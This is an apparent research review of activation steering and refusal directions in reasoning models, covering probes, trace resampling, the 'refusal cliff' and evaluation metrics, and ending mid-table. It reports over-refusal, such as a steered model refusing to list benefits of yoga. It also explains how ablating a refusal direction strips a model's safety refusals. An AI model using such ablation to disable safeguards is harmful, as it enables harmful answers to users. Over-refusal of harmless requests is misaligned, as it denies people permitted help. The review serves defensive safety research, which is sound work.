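# Steering refusal and safety directions while reasoning models think

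## Refusal directions, activation steering and reasoning models

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. An operator adds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, to the model's internal state as it produces text. Researchers have found vectors that correspond to sentiment, humour, truthfulness and refusal. Adding a refusal vector, known as a refusal direction, can make a model decline a request it would otherwise have answered.

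Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and users write prompts called jailbreaks to get around that training. An obvious defence is for whoever runs the model to steer it towards refusal. Most of what researchers know about this comes from chat models, which start answering at once, and much of it goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 first write out their working in a long thinking trace. Researchers are much less sure whether refusal directions can defend a model while it writes that trace.

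### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's message reaches the model inside a chat template, which uses fixed tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The end-of-prompt tokens are the template tokens between the user's last word and the first token the model writes. They have no content of their own, but researchers often look there for signs of what the model will do, because by then it has processed the whole request and has not yet written anything.

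A chat model answers a prompt directly, while a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the order: a start-of-thinking marker, the trace, an end-of-thinking marker, and then the answer. The model generates the trace the same way it generates the answer, one token at a time, with each new token becoming part of the input for the next.

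For each token, at each layer of the network, the model holds a vector called the residual stream. Write xᵢ for the residual stream of token i at the start of a layer. The layer then makes two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn, the attention step, brings in information from the current token and all earlier ones. MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the latest position into probabilities for the next token. A change to the stream at one position can therefore affect later positions either because later tokens attend to the altered vector or because the change alters which token the model writes.

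### Extracting, adding and removing a direction

Let h be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The usual way to find a refusal direction is difference-in-means:

r = (mean of h over refused prompts) − (mean of h over answered prompts)

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a steering defence, defines r this way, using activations at the last token of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues instead subtracted the mean over harmless prompts from the mean over harmful ones. The two methods average over nearly the same sets of prompts when a model refuses what it should, but the sets differ when a model answers many harmful requests, which is when a defence is most needed.

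Reasoning models have many more token positions to choose from, so Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged h over a set of positions, either the end-of-prompt tokens or every token of the thinking trace. The same prompt may also draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so they sampled up to 25 answers per prompt (five traces with five answers each) and scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. A prompt entered the refused group only if at least 80% of its answers scored below 0.2, and the answered group only if at least 80% scored above 0.8. For the direction taken from the trace, they labelled individual traces instead of prompts and required all five of a trace's answers to agree.

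Given r, activation addition shifts the stream:

h′ = h + αr

Here α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. Directional ablation removes whatever part of h lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ = r / ‖r‖ is r scaled to length 1

A two-dimensional example shows how differently these behave. Suppose two refused prompts have activations (4, 5) and (2, 5), and two answered prompts have activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The means are (3, 5) and (0, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the unit vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A jailbreak prompt with activation h = (1, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along r̂.

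| | Activation h | Component along r̂ | After adding r (α = 1) | New component | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of refused prompts | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (6, 9) | 10.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Mean of answered prompts | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Jailbreak prompt | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (4, 6) | 7.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |

Ablation makes the mean activations of refused and answered prompts identical, so on average the activations at that layer no longer distinguish the two groups. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. With α = 1, the average harmless prompt lands exactly on the refused mean, which is why steering every prompt tends to make the model refuse them all. The jailbreak prompt overshoots; α = 0.72 would have brought it level with the refused prompts. A prompt that the model would have refused without steering ends up at 10.8, far outside the range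 of ordinary activations.

α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it multiplies. Arditi and colleagues added the difference vector without rescaling it, which amounts to α = 1. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) scaled r to length 1, then used α = 100 on Gemma-2-9B and α = 2.5 on Llama-3-8B.

### The single direction in chat models

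Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a difference-in-means vector at every layer and end-of-prompt position. They then tested these vectors on separate validation prompts and chose the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, with the least change to other behaviour.

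Ablating that vector at every layer and position made the models comply with harmful instructions that they had almost always refused. Adding it at one layer, across all positions, made them refuse harmless instructions in a test of 100. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that poses can strain the body. The team also built the ablation permanently into the weights, so that the model could no longer write to the direction. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time. The edited Llama-2 7B did so 22.6% of the time with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

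An attacker would ablate the refusal direction, and the ablation experiments measured what an attacker would want to know. A defender would add the direction, but the addition experiments showed that a vector can make a model refuse harmless requests, not that it can make the model refuse only harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between safety and usefulness as the main obstacle to deploying plain steering, which is why some defences use a gate that steers only when an internal signal crosses a threshold.

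### Harmfulness apart from refusal

The vector that Arditi and colleagues extracted controlled refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that it mostly does not represent harmfulness, even though it was extracted from harmful and harmless prompts.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens after the user's instruction, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests, even though the instruction itself was intact. This led them to compare the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last instruction token, these cases clustered by harmfulness, so an answered harmful request sat near other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they clustered by behaviour, so the same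 request sat near harmless ones that the model also answered.

The difference-in-means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests, as adding the refusal direction does, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each harmless request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

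The first half of that result is the stronger one. "No" is the correct verdict on a harmless request, but it is also the kind of word that begins a refusal, so a vector that only promotes refusal words would produce it whatever the model's assessment of harm. When a reader raised much the same point under their post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the vector may work in a shallow way by directly eliciting refusal tokens. This matters quite a lot for a defence. Promoting the opening words of a refusal suits a model that is about to begin its answer, but it is less clear what such a vector should do in the middle of a paragraph of reasoning.

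The harmfulness signal looks more durable than the refusal signal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed it. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which detected persuasion-based harmful prompts with 75% accuracy on Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. Their harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than their refusal directions did. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly reports that subcategories of harm did not converge on one direction in Olmo 3 7B, and warns that a probe can score well on familiar data by picking up superficial wording. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions across both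 prompt and response positions.

### How many directions there are

Later work qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal, though intervening on one direction still works in practice. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They found several that controlled refusal, as well as cones of up to five dimensions in which any positive combination of the basis vectors also did. They also showed that two directions at right angles are not always independent, because intervening on one can change activations along the other in later layers.

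Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, and the relationship between the two rates was nearly the same for every direction. The choice of direction instead changed the style of the refusal. Ablation was more selective, since removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety categories.

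This conflicts slightly with the results of Wollschläger and colleagues, who found that steering with their optimised direction made models refuse more harmful prompts than steering with the difference-in-means direction, at any given level of over-refusal. The most likely explanation is that Joad and colleagues compared averages over different kinds of prompt, while Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to optimise the direction itself and penalised side effects. If so, a defender could gain from a better search method but would gain little from averaging over another category of refusal.

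*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent and most direct measurement of how many dimensions are needed to both induce and suppress refusal while keeping the text coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusal in general, as when the model is instructed to decline every request, even five dimensions were not enough. The experiments used two small chat models and 50 prompts per setting, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers.

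Adding extra dimensions does not always help push a model towards refusal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), adding the main direction in Qwen3-8B induced refusal. The second direction did so on some sentences but soon made the model output garbage, and the third and fourth had little effect, though an implementation error may explain this. Wrongful refusals may be harder to target than refusals of harmful requests. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), their activations spread over more dimensions, so removing one vector may miss much of the problem.

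### What thinking changes

A chat model's first tokens are already part of its answer, so whether it begins with "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure" depends on its activations at the boundary between prompt and response, and steering them there can determine whether it refuses. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before its answer, and all of them are in its context when it generates the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that refusal in such a model depends on the text of the reasoning trace as well as on the activations.

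That feedback can work for or against a defender. Suppose steering makes the model write early in its reasoning that the request looks dangerous. Everything it generates afterwards takes that sentence as input, so a small initial effect may grow into a firm refusal. Or the model may go on to reason that the user is probably a researcher, in which case the effect disappears. Small disturbances can also accumulate when an operator steers the whole trace, because steering alters the activations at every token and each new token attends to all the altered ones before it.

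A steering strength α that looks harmless in a chat model's short answers may still derail a reasoning model's longer output. Suppose α has a 0.01% chance at each token, independently, of permanently derailing the text. About 5% of outputs would fail within 512 tokens, the maximum length Arditi and colleagues generated, and about 55% would fail within 8,000 tokens of thinking. These figures are only illustrative, because real models sometimes recover from a bad step and errors are not independent.

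Claims that refusal steering "transfers" to reasoning models can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

*Weight transfer* concerns whether a direction found in one model keeps its meaning after the weights change. Developers often make a reasoning model by further training an existing one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for instance, is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1. A refusal direction from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B has the right number of dimensions for the reasoning model, but it may no longer represent refusal there. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result gives some reason to expect a harmfulness direction to survive, though they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, a much narrower change than learning to reason.

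*Position transfer* means taking a direction from the end-of-prompt tokens and applying it to tokens in the same model's thinking trace. Arditi and colleagues did a milder version of this in chat models when they extracted their vector at the prompt and added it at all positions, including those of the answer. Reasoning text is further from the prompt than a chat answer is, and it is also a more different kind of text.

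*Method transfer* means applying a defence designed on chat models to a reasoning model, keeping its rules for choosing layers, strengths and thresholds but usually extracting a new vector. AlphaSteer, for example, uses activations at the last prompt token to learn a matrix that turns an activation into a steering vector, which is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for malicious ones. If AlphaSteer worked on a reasoning model, that would show that the method transfers, but not whether any chat model's vector does.

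An experiment can easily change the model's weights and the token position at once. If someone takes a vector from a chat model's prompt tokens and adds it to a reasoning model's trace, and the steering fails, they cannot tell which of the two changes was responsible.

### Measuring safety

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful prompts with a harmful answer / all harmful prompts

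A lower attack success rate means a safer model, but the rate depends heavily on who judges whether an answer is harmful and how much text they see. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the number of generated tokens could change the rate by up to 30% when the judge was a simple search for refusal phrases. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same jailbroken outputs from two chat models to eight automated judges. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Comparisons within one paper, using one judge, are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

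Phrase matching is particularly poor at detecting refusals by reasoning models. On 50 hand-labelled responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Yang and colleagues found that it detected 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84%.

The over-refusal rate measures the cost:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / all harmless prompts

A typical test prompt for over-refusal looks alarming but is harmless, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. If a defence is evaluated only on attack success rate, a lower rate may just mean that the model refuses more prompts of both kinds.

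The StrongREJECT score grades how useful a harmful answer would be to the person asking. A judge model marks whether the answer refuses (0 or 1) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, rescale the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

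An answer that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that a score of 0 is typically a flat refusal, 0.25 a deflection, 0.5 partial help with caveats, and 1 full compliance. Souly and colleagues found that the score tracks human ratings well, with an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.580 for phrase matching.

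For steering, however, the score does not distinguish incoherent answers from refusals. Both get 0 because neither helps an attacker, so a vector strong enough to wreck the model's reasoning will look like an excellent defence. Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave unfinished outputs a score of 0. That was the cautious choice in a study of attacks, but a study of defences would then count every trace that never reached an answer as a successful defence. They showed the judge only the prompt and the final answer, so harmful material in the thinking trace itself would not affect the score. A study that reports a low score therefore also needs to report the over-refusal rate and accuracy on ordinary reasoning problems under the same steering.

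## Evidence from probes and resampling on when refusal is decided

Steering the middle of a reasoning model's trace may come too late if the model decided whether to refuse before it started thinking. If it decides only in the last few sentences, the effect of steering the prompt may have worn off by then. Researchers have mostly tried to locate this decision without steering. Some train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations at one position whether the model will refuse. Others resample, which means cutting a thinking trace at some point, running the model from there many times, and counting how often the outcome changes.

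### Reading the outcome at the first thinking token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used both probes and resampling on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They picked hard prompts because the safer models refused nearly everything in the standard benchmarks. The harmful set had 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 500 expert-written requests about national security and public safety. The harmless set had 6,750 prompts, most of which were chosen because they sound dangerous. Each model produced one reasoning trace and one answer per prompt, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one.

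Their probe, a logistic regression using only the last layer's activation at the first token of the trace, predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pooling the harmful and harmless prompts gave 0.90 to 0.97, but these figures are less informative because models refuse harmful prompts more often, so a probe that merely detected harm would also do fairly well. A control probe that used only the text of the first token scored 0.50 to 0.60 on the pooled prompts.

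Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 positions in the user's message and found that prediction was weak over most of the message but improved sharply near the end. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that chat models' activations at the last prompt token cluster by what the model is about to do.

During thinking the picture changes. Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the traces that end in refusal and those that end in compliance lie at each point t:

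J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the mean activations of the two groups, and tr Σ_W is the spread within the groups, summed over all dimensions. J was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. This U shape appeared in all four models and in five others, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

It would be easy to read the dip as indecision, but J falls whenever irrelevant variation grows, even if one direction still separates the groups perfectly well. Halfway through their traces, different prompts have led to very different text, and last-layer activations largely reflect whatever word comes next. A trained probe can ignore most of that variation. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes on the last-layer activation at the end of each sentence and found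 no such dip. In s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning samples, their F1 score for predicting a safe answer rose roughly in a straight line, from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many safe answers the probe catches with how many of its "safe" predictions are right. A baseline that guessed at the base rate scored 27.)

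Both studies found a signal before thinking starts, but in s1.1-7B much of the signal appears later. F1 and AUROC are on different scales, and the studies used different models and prompts, so the results do not show how much more s1.1-7B depends on its trace than Ri and colleagues' models do.

### Cutting traces short

Ri and colleagues next asked how much remains open once part of the trace exists. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, then

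continuation variance = average over traces of 4q(1 − q)

The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which a trace reaches when its answers split evenly. Suppose three traces are each cut at 20%, with eight answers sampled from each. The first trace gives eight refusals (q = 1), the second gives none (q = 0), and the third gives six (q = 0.75). They contribute 0, 0 and 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, which average to a continuation variance of 0.25.

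If every answer were a coin toss, the expected value with eight answers would be 0.875. At the 20% cut, the values were below 0.2 in all four models, and they kept falling as the cut moved later. A value of 0.2 could mean that about 5% of the answers from each cut trace go against the majority, or that the answers are evenly split for one trace in five and unanimous for the rest.

Two traces in the example end in opposite outcomes, yet both contribute zero to the continuation variance. Low variance at 20% therefore does not show that the prompt alone determined whether the model would refuse, because the outcome could have been determined during the first fifth of its thinking.

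The conclusion that later thinking rarely changes the outcome has a further problem. Ri and colleagues appear to have made the model answer immediately at each cut, as they did in a related experiment on thinking budgets. If all the answers from a trace refuse at the 20% cut and all of them comply at the 100% cut, the measure is zero at both cuts even though the outcome has reversed. The budget experiment shows some drift of this kind. In three of the four models, longer traces tended to produce more compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to comply less. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

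They also ran each prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. Thinking left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set.

### Changes of stance that change nothing

Traces often look like deliberation. A model writes that a request seems illegal, then that the user may be a novelist, then that it should be careful. To find out whether such turns matter, Ri and colleagues took 500 prompts with four traces each and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, neutral or leaning towards compliance. Wherever the stance flipped, they cut the trace just before and just after the flip, sampled 100 answers from each cut, and computed

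Δ = s × (q_after − q_before)

where q is again the share of answers that refuse, and s is +1 for a turn towards refusal and −1 for a turn towards compliance. Say a trace turns towards compliance. If 60 of the 100 answers refuse before the turn and 20 after it, Δ is 0.4, and the turn is *meaningful*, which is their term for a statistically significant shift in the answers. If 98 refuse before and 97 after, Δ is 0.01 and the turn is *performative*. It is also *locked*, because at least 95% of the answers already agreed before the turn.

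Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one flip. Of the flips, 71% to 92% were performative, and about three quarters happened when the outcome was already locked. The performative category includes some real but small effects, because with 100 answers on each side, a shift from 50% must reach about 14 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Meaningful flips moved the answers in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. Reasoning text can therefore change whether these models refuse, but it rarely does so in an ordinary trace, and a sentence like "I should not help with this" is weaker evidence about the answer than it seems.

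Chan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. On s1.1-7B, a linear probe on the activations predicted safe answers with an F1 score of 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano using the text of the traces.

### Resampling whole traces and single sentences

Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted prompts into refused and answered groups using 25 answers per prompt, five from each of five traces. They also used these answers to test directly whether the trace matters. For 2,446 prompts, they computed the standard deviation of the StrongREJECT scores over all of a prompt's answers and over the answers that share a trace. If every answer from one trace scores 0 and every answer from another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across the two traces and 0 within each, so the choice of trace accounts for all of the variation.

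| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace lowered the variation in every model, but part of the drop comes from how the variation is calculated. For example, if 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1, the standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace containing the 1 and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08. That is less than half the original figure, even though one stray answer is no evidence that the trace mattered. The averages for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B is much too large to explain this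 way.

Results from individual prompts are more convincing. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to educate someone on identity theft, and sampled ten answers from each of five reasoning traces. All ten answers were refusals for three of the traces and fully complied for the other two.

They then looked for the point where such traces diverge. They kept only prompts with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within traces, and sampled 32 of these for each of two models. They cut off every trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model complete its thinking and answer ten times from each cutoff.

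In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually over the trace.

In the distilled model, similar opening sentences led to very different scores. On the identity theft prompt, the opening "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to an average score of 0.98 over 15 runs, while "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led to an average of 0.00. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. In most of the published examples, the model refuses after openings that present the request as something another person wants and complies after openings that adopt it as the model's own task. Exceptions include an opening about figuring out how to educate someone on identity theft, which averaged only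 0.18.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, instead located the critical moment at the end of the trace. They trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of thinking. On harmful prompts, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the thinking, and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed sequence that closes the trace. They called this fall a refusal cliff. It appeared in models with poor safety records, among them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and was larger in deeper layers. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff, and sometimes the score rose.

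Yin and colleagues interpret this as a model that intends to refuse throughout its thinking and loses the intention at the last moment. The probe's training data make this hard to establish. The refusal examples were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had refused, and the other examples were harmless conversations from UltraChat that the model had answered. Harm and refusal therefore always occurred together in training, so a high score could reflect either. The probe was also trained only on the final token of each trace, so its scores for earlier tokens are extrapolations.

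The probe seems to track more than harm at the final token, since harmful prompts would otherwise still score high there. On the plateau, it may well be detecting only that the topic is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found a similar shift in chat models between the end of the user's request and the end of the whole prompt. A score that reflects harm in the middle of the trace and the coming answer at the end would also produce a cliff, even if the model's decision about whether to refuse never changed.

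Two further experiments strengthen the evidence for the cliff. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short and inserted the closing tokens early, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often, so the thinking must contribute to the fall. They also identified attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention step) whose output worked against refusal at the closing tokens. Switching off 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Because this experiment changes activations directly, it is stronger evidence than any probe, though Yin and colleagues warn that switching off heads may damage other abilities and that removing many can make generation collapse.

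A later study, *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), measured how strongly the activations of three DeepSeek distilled models pointed along refusal vectors taken from chat models. On harmful prompts, the distilled models' signal stayed fairly close to that of their chat counterparts until the end of the prompt, then dropped at the first generated token. The gap widened by 189% of the average signal size for the Llama 8B pair, 100% for the Qwen 14B pair and only 20% for the Qwen 7B pair.

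The drop may simply reflect how the models begin their responses. Distilled models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, whereas a chat model that refuses begins with "I'm sorry". A vector from a chat model will reflect that difference. The Llama distilled model also had a noticeable drop on harmless prompts. Yang, Yu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by intervening at this token, so the position matters, but the drop does not show that the model has stopped representing whether to refuse.

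### Whether the results agree

Different studies appear to place the decision about whether to refuse before thinking starts, in the first sentence of thinking, gradually over the course of thinking, or at its last tokens. These results differ mostly because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Prompts | What it measured | When the outcome appears settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Jailbreaks, expert-written harmful requests, alarming but harmless requests | Last-layer activations; answers from cut traces | Mostly by the first token, nearly always by 20% |
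| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Harmful and borderline; for sentences, only prompts whose outcome depends on the trace | Scores of resampled answers | First sentences (DeepSeek distilled Llama) or gradually (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| Yin and colleagues | Direct harmful requests and jailbreaks | Last-layer probe, with a comparison across layers | Last tokens of thinking |

The activation at the first thinking token depends only on the prompt and that token. If a model answers the same prompt five times and starts with "Okay" each time, the activation is identical across runs, and so is any probe's prediction. Ri and colleagues' probe can therefore predict which prompts a model tends to refuse, but not which runs on the same prompt will end in refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence experiment studied those differences between runs, on prompts selected for having them, so both results can be true of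 the same model.

Such prompts are a small minority for GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of Ri and colleagues' four main models that was also in the sentence experiment. Its standard deviation per prompt averaged 0.045, so at most about a tenth of the prompts can have reached the 0.43 needed for selection. They would barely affect an average over all prompts, such as the continuation variance. Yamaguchi and colleagues also let the model resume thinking after each cut, which allowed it to change course, whereas Ri and colleagues apparently did not.

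The cliff is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Part of its conflict with Ri and colleagues' findings is only apparent, because they measured the distance between refused and answered traces, while Yin and colleagues measured a score on harmful prompts. If that score drops mainly in traces that are about to end in a harmful answer, those traces move away from the refused ones. The distance between the groups then grows at the end of thinking, as Ri and colleagues found.

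At least for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Yin and colleagues' account conflicts with the results of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found that a compliant opening sentence nearly always led to a harmful answer on their selected prompts. Given that result, it makes little sense to say that the model still intended to refuse until the closing tokens. The simplest explanation is that the plateau in the probe scores mostly reflects the model's recognition of harm. However, the two studies used different prompts, and nobody has run Yin and colleagues' probe on traces where resampling had shown that the outcome was settled.

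Training probably matters as well. DeepSeek's distilled models learned by imitating a larger model and have no documented safety training. Qwen3-8B is also distilled. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies in its trace, which would explain why its refusals on disputed prompts form gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that they cannot attribute the contrast in their sentence experiment to training alone, because the two models also differ in size.

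### Why a readable decision need not be a fixed one

A probe can be highly accurate even when it is still quite uncertain whether the model will refuse a given prompt. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes the two halves would have an AUROC of 0.90, in the middle of Ri and colleagues' range, but one run in ten on every prompt would still go against its prediction.

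A probe also predicts what a model will do if nobody intervenes. A prediction that the model will probably comply doesn't show whether one different sentence would make it refuse, as it would on the identity theft prompt.

Studies outside safety have found the same gap between prediction and control. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues predicted from activations before the trace, with very high confidence, whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. Steering along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision was reversed, the model often rationalised it in the trace instead of resisting it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted final answers before any reasoning with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering along the probe's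 direction changed answers far more often than steering at right angles to it. But the researchers did not conclude that they had edited an earlier commitment, because the vector may simply have made certain words more likely when the model wrote its answer.

### Where these results suggest steering

Ri and colleagues' results suggest steering at the end of the prompt and during the first fifth of the trace, and give a defender reason to doubt that later steering will do much. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest steering at the first sentence in DeepSeek's distilled models, and sustained steering over much of the trace in GPT-OSS-20B. The cliff suggests steering at the tokens that close the trace. Chan and colleagues' probes are better suited to a gate, which could read the activations partway through the trace and steer only when a harmful answer looks likely.

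All of these are guesses about where to intervene, and the ones that rest on probes call for caution because Ri, Chan and Yin and their colleagues all took their main readings from the last layer. That layer's output affects only the choice of the next token, since later tokens attend to the residual stream as it enters each layer. A vector added there at the first thinking token could therefore influence the answer only by changing the second token of the trace. A defender has to steer at an earlier layer, where the direction that predicts refusal may be different or may not exist yet.

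The resampling results have a different weakness. Replacing an opening sentence changes every token in it, and all later tokens attend to those tokens at every layer. Adding a single vector is a much cruder change, which might make the model write the cautious opening or might make the text incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested openings that the model had written on its own, on prompts where it could already either refuse or comply. If the model answers a prompt in all 25 runs, there may be no natural refusing trace for steering to bring about.

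## Experiments on whether a direction found at the prompt works during thinking

Researchers usually take a chat model's refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Two controlled studies have tested whether a direction taken there still affects refusal in a model that thinks before it answers. Both tried to weaken refusal, which shows whether the direction is part of the refusal mechanism, but defenders want to strengthen refusal.

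### Two directions in four models

For each of their four reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted a prompt direction from the end-of-prompt tokens and a thinking direction from the whole trace. They computed both from three quarters of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and kept the other 487 for testing. Then they ablated one direction at a time, at every layer and every token position, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

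The prompt and thinking directions generally had low cosine similarity, and the selected thinking direction came from four to eight layers deeper than the prompt direction.

In three of the four models, the prompt direction had about as much effect during thinking as the thinking direction did. From the low similarity between the two directions alone, one would expect the prompt direction to have little effect. Suppose their cosine is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. If an activation lies entirely along the thinking direction, ablating the prompt direction leaves 96% of its component along the thinking direction. Adding a prompt vector of length 10 moves an activation by only 2 along the thinking direction.

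| Model | Mean score on 24 prompts, thinking direction ablated | Mean score on 24 prompts, prompt direction ablated | Refusal rate on 487 prompts, no ablation | Refusal rate, thinking direction ablated | Refusal rate, prompt direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
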